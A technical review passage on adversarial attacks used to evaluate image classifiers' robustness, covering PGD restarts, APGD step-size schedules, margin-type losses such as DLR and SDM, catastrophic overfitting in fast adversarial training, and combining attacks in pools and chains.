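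For six published CIFAR-10 defences, increasing the number of PGD runs from one to 20, with uniform starts, lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Using ODI to choose the starts of those 20 runs instead lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. The defence with the largest drop fell from 56.49% to 39.52%, which moved it from third place to last. The top two also changed places, so the choice of starting points can affect which defence looks best.

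A longer version of the attack, with 20 runs of 150 steps, reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.00%. An earlier attack that cycles through target classes had reduced it to 44.03%, but used 60 times as many gradient computations (180,000 per image). Part of this reduction in computation may come from the step-size schedule, which Tashiro and colleagues also tuned.

ODI's weights are chosen without regard to the true class, so some of them move the starting point away from misclassification. The first ODI run was sometimes worse than the first run from a uniform start, and ODI's advantage appeared as the number of runs grew. ODI is therefore a poor choice for a test limited to one run. Its step size and number of steps matter little. On one network, average accuracy stayed within 0.05 points across ten combinations of the two.

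### Varying the direction instead of the start

A search can also explore more widely within a single run. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, introduced the Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG), which combines the current gradient with the previous search direction:

sᵗ = gᵗ + β · sᵗ⁻¹

The attack then steps along the sign of sᵗ. It recomputes the coefficient β at each step from the change in the gradient:

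β = ⟨gᵗ, gᵗ − gᵗ⁻¹⟩ / ⟨sᵗ⁻¹, gᵗ⁻¹ − gᵗ⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. β can be large or negative, so consecutive steps may differ much more than in PGD. ACG moved further per step than APGD, and the leading wrong class changed more often during ACG's runs.

Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 robust models, using runs of 100 steps and the same rule for adjusting the step size. One ACG run from the centre of the feasible set did at least as well as five APGD runs on about three quarters of the models. The centre matches the original image except at pixels close to 0 or 1, so the ACG run required no randomness. The two attacks took nearly the same time per step.

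Restarts are still useful, though. On all 17 CIFAR-100 models, going from one run to five raised ACG's success rate (by 0.22 to 0.63 points) more than APGD's (by 0.07 to 0.36). A wide-ranging search seems to benefit more from a new start, perhaps because its runs overlap less. The restarts used uniform starts, so the experiment does not show how ACG compares with PGD from ODI starts.

The follow-up paper *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) found that β sometimes reached about 500. The previous direction then far outweighs the current gradient, so ACG repeats almost the same step. Limiting β and changing the step-size schedule gave lower robust accuracy than both ACG and APGD on more than 90% of 30 models, typically by 0.1 to 0.4 points compared with ACG.

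### One gradient step from a random start

FGSM uses only one gradient, so the attack fails if the gradient at the original image is misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that adversarial training with one-step attacks can produce such gradients. The training loss falls if the network becomes robust, but also if its gradient stops pointing towards damaging changes.

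They compared an ordinary ImageNet network with one adversarially trained on single-step attacks. The cosine similarity between one-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.13 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the adversarially trained one, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The adversarially trained network's loss curved so sharply around the images that the gradient there poorly predicted the loss further out. The loss was not flat around the images, since this network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's.

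Their remedy, R+FGSM, spends part of the budget on a random move before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + α · sign(r), where r is Gaussian noise
x″ = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇L(x′, y))

The two moves add up to at most ε per pixel, so the attack stays within the budget. *Torchattacks* (2020), a library of attacks, gives an example with ε = 8/255 and α = 4/255. With these values, each pixel ends up either 8/255 away from its original value or back at it. The gradient step is half the size of FGSM's, but R+FGSM computes the gradient outside the distorted region, and Tramèr and colleagues found it considerably stronger than FGSM. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) treats such a result on adversarially trained networks as a sign of gradient masking, because random moves should not beat moves along an informative gradient.

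Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, brought random starts back into adversarial training. For each training image, they drew a uniform start, took one FGSM step of size α and clipped the total change to ε. The size of α determines how far the final point lies from the original image. Leave the pixel range aside and consider a pixel that the step moves upwards, from a random start between −ε and ε:

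- With α = ε, the pixel lands between 0 and 2ε. Half the time it passes ε and clipping returns it there, and otherwise its change averages ε/2. The overall average is 0.5 × ε + 0.5 × 0.5ε = 0.75ε.
- With α = 1.25ε, the pixel lands between 0.25ε and 2.25ε. It reaches the limit 62.5% of the time and otherwise averages 0.625ε, which gives about 0.86ε overall.
- With α = 2ε, every pixel ends at the limit.

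Wong and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested them with ten runs of 50-step PGD:

| Start during training | Step size | Average change per pixel | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | ε | 0.00% |
| Uniform | 8/255 | 0.75ε | 44.01% |
| Uniform | 10/255 | 0.86ε | 46.06% |
| Uniform | 16/255 | ε | 0.00% |

The 10/255 version took 12 minutes to train. Training with seven-step PGD and the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and gave 50.69% robust accuracy, so the faster method produced a somewhat less robust model.

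Wong and colleagues attributed the success of the uniform start to training examples that cover the whole feasible set instead of only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by training with PGD but moving every final example to a corner. Accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the network did not need examples from the interior. They argued that the random start helps mainly by making the total change smaller, which keeps the attack where the linear approximation is more accurate. In support of this, FGSM training with no random start and a step of 7/255 gave 45.35%, close to the 45.60% for the uniform start and well above the 36.35% for a full step of 8/255. All three figures come from training stopped before any collapse.

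Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation. R+FGSM with α = ε/2 changes pixels by only about 0.5ε on average if the random and gradient signs are unrelated, yet Wong and colleagues report that training with it does not produce networks robust to full-strength PGD. More varied starts seem to add little. In *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2020) put two ODI-style steps before the FGSM step, and accuracy under PGD rose from 45.25% to 45.57% while training time doubled.

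### Catastrophic overfitting

The zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. A network trained with one-step attacks gains some robustness at first, then loses nearly all of it within about one pass through the training data. In one run by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A tester using only FGSM would have concluded that the network's robustness had about doubled.

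PGD exposes the collapse because it recomputes the gradient after leaving the distorted region, but only if it takes enough steps. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a network through its collapse. The network's accuracy against three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD made it misclassify most of the images. Three steps of that size can move a pixel by at most 6/255, which is less than the 8/255 budget.

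Wong and colleagues used a PGD check on a small batch of training images to stop training before the collapse. This recovered 38.86% accuracy for the network trained with attacks that started at the original images and 40.38% for the one trained with steps of 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was still zero at 10/255.

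They also measured how well the gradient at an image agrees with the gradient at a random point nearby. Agreement dropped sharply during the collapse, and penalizing disagreement during training prevented the collapse. These results describe the geometry of the failure, but they don't explain what the network has learned or why training does not recover, which work from 2025 and 2026 addresses.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes the collapse partly to forgetting features that help to recognise more than one class. A measure of how much classes share features fell steeply along with robust accuracy, but this does not establish which caused the other.

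*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) examines how the gradient is spread across pixels. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, even when a few pixels account for most of the gradient. The paper instead adapts the norm of the step to the gradient, and this method avoided collapse at ε = 8/255 without random noise. The result agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that randomness is not essential.

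Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data that later triggers a particular prediction. They argue that the changes FGSM computes on a collapsed network contain patterns specific to the true class, and that the network classifies by those patterns. This would explain how accuracy on attacked images can match or exceed accuracy on clean ones. With ε = 16/255, one of their networks ended training with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD. Fine-tuning on clean images helped only for a while, but a penalty on unusually large or small weights kept training stable.

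Pan argues that training does not undo the damage because the damage has little effect on the training loss. Within 100 training batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights over recent batches kept its robustness at 44–46% throughout. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the one-step attack along the way. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared.

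This result fits with the other accounts, since weights can drift towards a solution that relies on trigger-like patterns. It also led to a fix, which is to reset the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on held-out images. Pan applied this to a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs, and no run collapsed afterwards. The reset did not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too.

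## Setting the step size and the objective during a run

Once a PGD run has its starting point, its path depends on the step size and the surrogate loss. Standard PGD fixes both in advance. Stronger attacks shorten the step as the run proceeds, replace cross-entropy with a loss that follows the model's decision more closely, or switch losses partway through.

### How a fixed step stalls

With a fixed step size, a run can jump back and forth over a maximum without reaching it. The loss from the earlier example, 2δ − 25δ², peaks at 0.04 when δ = 0.04. With α = 0.03, the run moves from 0 to 0.03, overshoots to 0.06, where the slope is negative, and returns to 0.03. It then alternates between those two points, so its best loss stays at 0.0375. Halving the step to 0.015 at δ = 0.03 moves the run to 0.045, with a loss of 0.0394. Halving it again moves the run to 0.0375, with a loss of 0.0398.

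Croce and Hein saw similar stalling on real networks. They ran 1,000 steps of PGD on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. The loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was extremely small, and those small steps gave no better final results. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

One remedy is to randomize the step sizes. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws a new step size for each pixel at every step, uniformly between 0 and twice the intended average. A pixel then rarely returns to exactly the same value, so the run does not settle into a cycle. On the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, 100 of these steps lowered accuracy to 91.68%, while 500 ordinary PGD steps lowered it only to 91.91%. On the CIFAR-10 network, random steps lowered accuracy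 by 1.1 points more than ordinary PGD in a 20-step run, but by only 0.09 points more in a 100-step run.

Another remedy is to shorten the step at set times. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, usually began with a step size of 0.1 and divided it by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They used Adam, an optimiser that scales each coordinate's step by its recent gradients. The common alternative, constant sign steps of about ε/10 on cross-entropy, was suboptimal on every model they had tested over the previous year. They also warned that the right schedule depends on the optimiser, model and dataset, so the tester has to tune it for each new defence.

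### Auto-PGD

APGD removes this tuning by setting its step size from the progress of the run. The tester chooses only the number of steps. Write P for the projection onto the feasible set and η for the current step size. Under l∞, a run works as follows:

1. Set η to 2ε and take an ordinary PGD step from the starting point.
2. At each later step, compute the point that PGD would move to: z = P(xᵗ + η · sign(gᵗ)).
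3. Combine this with the previous move: xᵗ⁺¹ = P(xᵗ + 0.75(z − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹)).
4. Keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far.
5. At each checkpoint, decide whether to halve η. After halving it, continue from the best point instead of the current one.

A step of 2ε can take a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, so the run begins by exploring widely. The momentum term, the last in line 3, restrains these jumps. Suppose a pixel starts at its upper limit, a change of +ε, and the first step takes it to −ε. If its gradient then changes sign, plain PGD would send it back to +ε. APGD moves it up by 0.75 × 2ε and down by 0.25 × 2ε, so it lands on its original value.

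The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. A 100-step run therefore has checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If APGD halves the step size at all of them, η ends at ε/128.

APGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At step 22, for example, η can stay the same only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised it.
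- η did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The condition on the best loss detects cycles that the step count misses. For example, if the loss repeatedly rises slightly for three steps and then falls sharply on the fourth, it increases on 75% of steps but the run makes no progress.

The checkpoints are fractions of the total number of steps, so a longer run also explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's tests, runs with larger budgets raised the loss more slowly at first but to a higher final value. With budgets from 25 to 1,000 steps, APGD always reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum, and it almost always reached a lower robust accuracy.

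They then compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained for l∞ robustness. These used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had five runs of 100 steps. With cross-entropy as the loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. This is a demanding comparison because a tester does not know in advance which version of PGD will do best on a given model.

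On many models, APGD was only slightly stronger than the best version of PGD. On a CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy was 44.56% under APGD and 44.81% under the best PGD version. The gap could be much larger with a poorly chosen version of PGD. On a network trained with a less compute-intensive form of adversarial training, robust accuracy was 43.30% under APGD and ranged from 43.63% to 48.83% under the six PGD versions, with the largest step size giving the weakest attack.

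On most of the models where APGD lost, 2ε was the best fixed step. On a network trained with feature scattering, for example, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 57.31% with steps of 2ε and to 67.38% with steps of ε/10, while APGD reduced it to 62.03%. Croce and Hein suspected that these defences distort the loss surface so much that ordinary gradient ascent works badly. PGD with huge steps then acts more like a random search partly guided by the gradient, and APGD loses this advantage when it shortens its steps.

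### When large logits erase the gradient

A good step size cannot help if the loss gives no useful direction. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

so it lowers the true class's logit and raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. If the model is almost certain of the true class, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term nearly vanishes. A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so a tiny gradient does no harm by itself. The trouble begins when the computer rounds it to exactly zero, because the sign of zero is zero and the pixel does not move.

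A model can cause this without becoming any more robust. Suppose there are two classes and the true class's logit is 11 higher, which gives the other class a small but harmless probability of about 0.00002. Multiplying both logits by 10 leaves every decision unchanged but widens the gap to 110, and the other class's probability falls to about 10⁻⁴⁸. That is too small for the single-precision numbers most networks use, so the computer stores it as zero.

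Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence with 81.30% clean accuracy. Nearly all the entries in its cross-entropy gradient were exactly zero, so 100 steps of PGD had almost no effect. When they repeated the attack with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000, PGD became far more effective, although the classifier's decisions did not change. In the comparison of 43 models, which used the original logits, all six versions of PGD and APGD with cross-entropy left this network's accuracy at 78.94%. PGD with the margin loss described below reduced it to 40.21%.

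### Losses that follow the decision

The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner compares the true class with its closest rival:

CW(x, y) = −z_y + max_{i≠y} z_i

Unlike cross-entropy, the margin loss is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the input. Suppose the first of three classes is the true one. For probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, the margin loss is −0.29. For 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, it is 0.11, so the misclassified case has the higher loss. The margin loss also avoids the softmax, so its gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. It still scales with the logits, and an extreme rescaling could in principle make it fail too.

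The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which Croce and Hein introduced, removes the dependence on scale:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ is the largest logit and z₍₃₎ the third largest. With logits of 5, 3 and 1 and the first class true, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 10 or adding 7 to each doesn't change the loss. For a correctly classified input, the loss lies between −1 and 0. The denominator makes it higher at points where the top two logits are close together and far above the third, which is where the decision is about to change.

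A targeted version aims at one chosen class t:

DLR_t(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The targeted loss needs a different denominator from the untargeted loss. If it used the untargeted denominator, z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎, and the target class t were ranked third, the loss would equal −1 wherever the model was correct, and its gradient would be zero.

On the same 43 models, the choice of loss affected average robust accuracy more than the change from PGD to APGD did:

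| Loss | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | APGD | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 |

Some losses failed severely on individual defences, which the averages don't show. Attacks using cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 defence with 85.58% accuracy, while either of the other losses reduced it to below 1%. On another defence, the lowest accuracy reached was 56.71% with the margin loss and 35.15% with DLR. The margin loss never beat DLR by more than five points on any model, so DLR is the safer choice when a tester can use only one of them. For l2 attacks, the three losses differed little.

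Cross-entropy remains useful against defences that add randomness to the classifier. Under such a defence, a point that barely crosses the decision boundary may be classified correctly on the next pass. Maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the confidence in the true class after the first error, and cross-entropy was the best single loss in Croce and Hein's tests of these defences.

### Imbalanced gradients

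The margin loss also has a weakness, because it combines two gradients that may conflict. One raises the largest wrong-class logit, z_max, and the other lowers the true class's logit, z_y. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, studied cases in which one gradient dominates the other and pushes the attack in the wrong direction.

Their illustration has one input coordinate, two classes and a budget of 2. At the starting point, the true class's logit falls steeply as the input increases, while the wrong class's logit rises gently as the input decreases. The steeper slope dominates the margin gradient, so the attack moves to +2, where the model is still correct. The adversarial example is at −2, and an attack that only increased the wrong class's logit would have found it.

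To measure the problem in a real network, Ma and colleagues considered only the input coordinates where the two gradients have opposite signs. They summed the absolute net gradients where the z_max term is larger in magnitude, did the same where the −z_y term is larger, and divided the bigger sum by the smaller. For example, if there are two such coordinates, and the z_max and −z_y terms contribute 3 and −1 at one and 1 and −4 at the other, the net gradients are 2 and −3, so the ratio is 1.5. A high ratio is a warning sign, not a measure of robustness, because an attack can move to a point where the gradients are better balanced.

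They then ran 20-step PGD on each term of the margin loss separately. On a network with ordinary adversarial training, the full loss worked better than either term, but on four defences with high ratios, raising z_max alone worked better than the full loss. The step size was the same in every case, so the differences came from the objective.

The margin decomposition attack uses this finding. For the first 20 of its 100 steps, it optimises one term of the margin, alternating between terms from run to run. For the other 80, it optimises the full margin. In both stages, the step size starts near 2ε and falls smoothly towards zero. On six of 17 defences, the attack lowered robust accuracy by over two points more than the best competing untargeted attack did.

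Label smoothing is one likely cause of the imbalance. This training method asks the network to give the true class less than full probability and to spread the rest evenly over the other classes, which flattens the gradients of the wrong logits. Ma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without it:

| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
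| Ordinary with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Under PGD, label smoothing appeared to make the adversarially trained network nearly six points more robust, but there was no improvement under the stronger attack.

Some of the gains from margin decomposition come from its larger steps. On the feature-scattering network, margin decomposition reduced robust accuracy to 42.16%, compared with 69.35% for PGD with steps of ε/10. But Croce and Hein had lowered robust accuracy on that network by about ten points just by raising PGD's step from ε/10 to 2ε, while keeping the cross-entropy loss. Gradient imbalance therefore probably explains only part of the 27-point gap.

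### One target class per run

The margin loss also changes its target whenever a different wrong class has the highest logit among the wrong classes, which can trap a run. Gowal and colleagues give an example with one input coordinate and three linear logits. One wrong class's logit gets closer to the true class's towards the right end of the allowed interval but never exceeds it. The other wrong class's logit does exceed it towards the left end. The margin loss uses the larger of the two wrong logits, so it is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends. A run that starts to the right of this minimum climbs to the right end and fails. If half of all starts lead there, two random starts find the adversarial example 75% of the time.

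The MultiTargeted attack gives each run a single target class t and maximises z_t − z_y. If the model is linear across the feasible set, this difference is linear too. If the set is also convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), gradient ascent reaches the maximum from any start, so one run per wrong class is guaranteed to find the best attack. In a million trials with random linear classifiers, three classes and two runs, ordinary PGD found 96.16% of the possible attacks and MultiTargeted found all of them. When only one wrong class was within reach, PGD's figure fell to 92.39%. Robust models tend to have fewer classes within reach, so MultiTargeted's advantage should be larger on them.

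No such guarantee holds for deep networks, but adversarially trained ones are often close to linear around an image, and MultiTargeted improved on PGD where this was true. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 180,000 gradient computations per image for each attack, MultiTargeted reduced robust accuracy to 44.05% and tuned PGD reduced it to 44.51%. On their MNIST network, whose loss is much less linear, PGD did slightly better, reducing it to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. When the loss has many local maxima for every target, it is better to use the runs to try different starting points with one loss.

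The number of runs grows with the number of classes, which is a problem for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Gowal and colleagues limited MultiTargeted to the wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Targeting just the top two beat PGD with the same computation on all three ImageNet models they tested. A network with added denoising layers looked more robust than a standard one under PGD, but the two looked equally robust under MultiTargeted.

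Croce and Hein found a similar pattern with DLR. Nine targeted APGD runs beat five untargeted ones on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet models, by up to 12.5 points, but the targeted attack also used more steps per image (900 instead of 500). On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

Targets do not make up for a poor step size. Ma and colleagues ran MultiTargeted with small fixed steps of ε/10 against a defence that trains on interpolated adversarial examples, and measured a robust accuracy of 66.30%. Targeted APGD with the DLR loss reduced the defence's accuracy to 37.53%. Once the attack had both targets and long early steps, splitting the margin into its two terms added little. The targeted version of margin decomposition came within 0.06 points of targeted APGD on 13 of the 17 defences, though it beat it by 1.5 points on another.

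### Changing the objective within a run

Cycling through targets takes many runs, but several attacks try to get the same variety in one run by changing the loss during it. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) divides a PGD run into two or three stages and gives each stage a different loss. Compared with the corresponding single-loss attacks, combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered robust accuracy by 1.05 points on average, and combining cross-entropy with DLR lowered it by 1.39 points. All the runs began at the original image, so the gain did not come from random starts.

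The objective can also change gradually. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, maximise

p_max − p_y + λ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²

where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class and p(x) is the full list of class probabilities. The last term rewards any change in those probabilities, and its weight λ falls steadily to zero during the run. Its gradient gives most weight to the classes whose probabilities have already moved furthest, so early steps keep pushing in a direction that has begun to work. By the end, only the difference between the two probabilities remains, and the extra term cannot distort the final answer.

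### SDM and misleadingly high losses

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, start from a pair of points that two attacks found for the same CIFAR-10 image:

| | True class | Leading wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | Fails |
| Second point | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | Succeeds |

The first point has the higher loss because its true class has the lower probability, but the other 69.75% is spread over nine classes, and none of them overtakes the true one. At the second point, most of the remaining probability is in a single class. With ten classes, any cross-entropy loss between 0.69 and 2.30 (a true-class probability between 50% and 10%) can occur with either a correct or an incorrect classification, and both points fall in that range.

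Mean losses can mislead in the same way. Durgule found that the mean losses of two adversarially trained networks differed by only 0.052 after 20 PGD steps, and concluded that mean loss does not reliably show which network is more robust.

Liu and colleagues studied how often such failures occur using 190 images on which, for one ResNet-18 network, PGD failed but an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss succeeded. PGD's unsuccessful points had a cross-entropy loss 0.105 higher on average than the other attack's successful points. Sequential difference maximization (SDM) failed on only 20 of these images.

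SDM divides its steps into cycles, and each cycle into stages with different losses. A 500-step run has four cycles of five stages, with 25 steps per stage. Every stage continues from the point that the previous one reached. The first stage simply lowers the true class's probability by maximising −p_y. The later stages try to move the freed probability into one wrong class. While the model is still correct, the loss in stage n is

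L_n = (p_max − p_y) / (p_max − p₍ₙ₎ + ζ)

where p₍ₙ₎ is the nth largest probability and ζ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The numerator is negative until the attack succeeds. Lowering p₍ₙ₎ makes the denominator larger, which brings the ratio closer to zero and so raises the loss. At the first point in the table, the third-ranked class has 9.83%, so L₃ is −0.1001/0.1041, or about −0.96. Stage 3 therefore pushes that class down as well as narrowing the gap at the top, and stages 4 and 5 do the same to the classes ranked below it.

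In stage 2, as long as the model is correct, the second-ranked class is also the highest-ranked wrong class, so the denominator is just ζ. A constant factor does not affect sign steps, so the stage amounts to maximising p_max − p_y.

Liu and colleagues gave each attack 500 steps per image and tested four defences on each of three datasets, using a ResNet-34 and ε = 8/255. These are average success rates, so higher figures mean a stronger attack:

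| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.3% | 72.3% | 74.7% |
| APGD | 50.1% | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| PGD-style attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss | 52.5% | 75.8% | 77.7% |
| SDM | 54.3% | 77.4% | 80.2% |

SDM beat APGD by more than four points on each dataset. APGD's results follow PGD's closely on every defence, as one would expect if both maximise cross-entropy. SDM's lead over the Carlini–Wagner loss is smaller, at 1.5 to 2.6 points, and is a better estimate of how much the cycles and stages add once the loss is well chosen. APGD also had to split its 500 steps into ten runs of 50, which shortened its exploration.

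SDM's advantage also depends on the perturbation budget. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it had the highest success rate of the four attacks up to ε = 12/255, but APGD was slightly ahead from 16/255 upwards. SDM also brings back some of the tuning that APGD was designed to avoid. Liu and colleagues chose the numbers of cycles, stages and steps by experiment, and they acknowledge that a new model or dataset may need different ones.

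### Changing only the first gradient

A much smaller change can also be effective. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity compute APGD's first gradient from cross-entropy and all later ones from DLR, leaving the algorithm otherwise unchanged. APGD's first step has size 2ε, so under l∞ the cross-entropy gradient moves almost every pixel to one of its limits before DLR is used.

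A further refinement changes the loss for the first few steps after the initial gradient. For each image, the attack finds the class ranked tenth and uses a reversed targeted DLR loss to push the image away from it. The ranking changes quickly at first, and once it settles, the attack switches to ordinary DLR.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 92.44% clean accuracy, a single 100-step run gave these results:

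| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| First gradient from DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s |
| First gradient from cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| The same with the added early steps | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted APGD, for comparison | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The full version closed most of the gap between untargeted and targeted APGD in about a seventh of the time. It came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on 11 of 12 networks. On the other, which recognises house numbers, it left 64.72% and the targeted attack left 64.02%. The results do not show why cross-entropy makes a better start, but one possible reason is that its gradient involves all the wrong classes, whereas DLR's involves only the top three logits, so the search settles early on whichever wrong class is ahead.

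### The probability margin attack

The probability margin attack (PMA) applies the two stages of margin decomposition to probabilities instead of logits. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) present its loss, p_max − p_y, as new, but Sriramanan and colleagues had maximised the same difference, with an extra term, four years earlier.

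The gradient shows how this loss differs from the margin between logits. Let L be the usual cross-entropy, −log p_y, and let L_max be log p_max, which rises as the leading wrong class becomes more probable. Adding the two gives the logit margin, z_max − z_y. The gradient of the probability margin is a weighted version of the same sum:

∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y ∇L + p_max ∇L_max

While the true class's score is well ahead, the loss puts most of its weight on lowering that score, and any wrong class can gain. As one wrong class catches up, more of the weight shifts to raising that class's score. The loss therefore moves from an untargeted objective towards a targeted one without a schedule.

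Xie and colleagues tested it on 29 leading robust models. With ordinary PGD or APGD steps, it gave robust accuracy 0.03 to 1.56 points lower on every model than the best of cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin. The gains were largest on ImageNet, which has the most classes. The full PMA optimizes one of the two probabilities for the first 25 of its 100 steps and their difference for the other 75. According to the published algorithm, the first run begins by lowering p_y, as SDM does.

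One of the 29 models has the same architecture, training method and clean accuracy as the CIFAR-10 network in the hybrid APGD experiment. With 100 steps, the attacks of Xie and colleagues gave these results on it:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 70.31% |
| PGD, DLR | 68.31% |
| PGD, logit margin | 68.22% |
| PGD, probability margin | 68.10% |
| PGD, alternating losses | 67.46% |
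| Margin decomposition | 67.42% |
| PMA | 67.33% |

The three margin-type losses give results within about 0.2 points of one another when the attack keeps the same loss throughout. Every attack that changes its loss during the run does at least 0.6 points better, and hybrid APGD, at 67.44%, falls in the same narrow range. On this network, changing the loss partway matters more than which margin the attack uses. The attacks that change it differ by about a dozen of the 10,000 test images, too few to rank them.

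AutoAttack gave 67.31% on this model, and PMA came within 0.4 points of it on all 29 models while taking about 3% of the time. The models all come from the RobustBench leaderboard, so a new defence may behave differently. When the true class's probability is close to 1, both terms of the probability margin's gradient shrink towards zero, as the cross-entropy gradient does. PMA and SDM can therefore have the same rounding failure on models with very large logits, and a tester should rescale the logits first or add a run with DLR.

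## Running several attacks side by side or in series

Every loss in these experiments failed on some defence, so relying on one attack is risky. Running several attacks on each image reduces the risk. In a pool, each attack runs separately, starting from the original image or its own random point nearby, and an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. In a chain, each attack starts from the point the previous one reached.

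### What pools and chains can find

Suppose a tester has two attacks, A and B, and five images. The results below are made up.

| Image | A from the original | B from the original | B from A's end point | Pool | Chain, last point only | Chain, both points kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | succeeds | fails | succeeds | broken | broken | broken |
| 2 | fails | succeeds | fails | broken | – | – |
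| 3 | fails | fails | succeeds | – | broken | broken |
| 4 | succeeds | fails | fails | broken | – | broken |
| 5 | fails | fails | fails | – | – | – |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The pool misses image 3, where B succeeds only because it starts from the better point that A reached. The chain misses image 2, where A moves the point to a place where B gets stuck. On image 4, A finds an adversarial example, but B then moves it to a point that the model classifies correctly. This can happen when B maximises cross-entropy, which is sometimes higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one.

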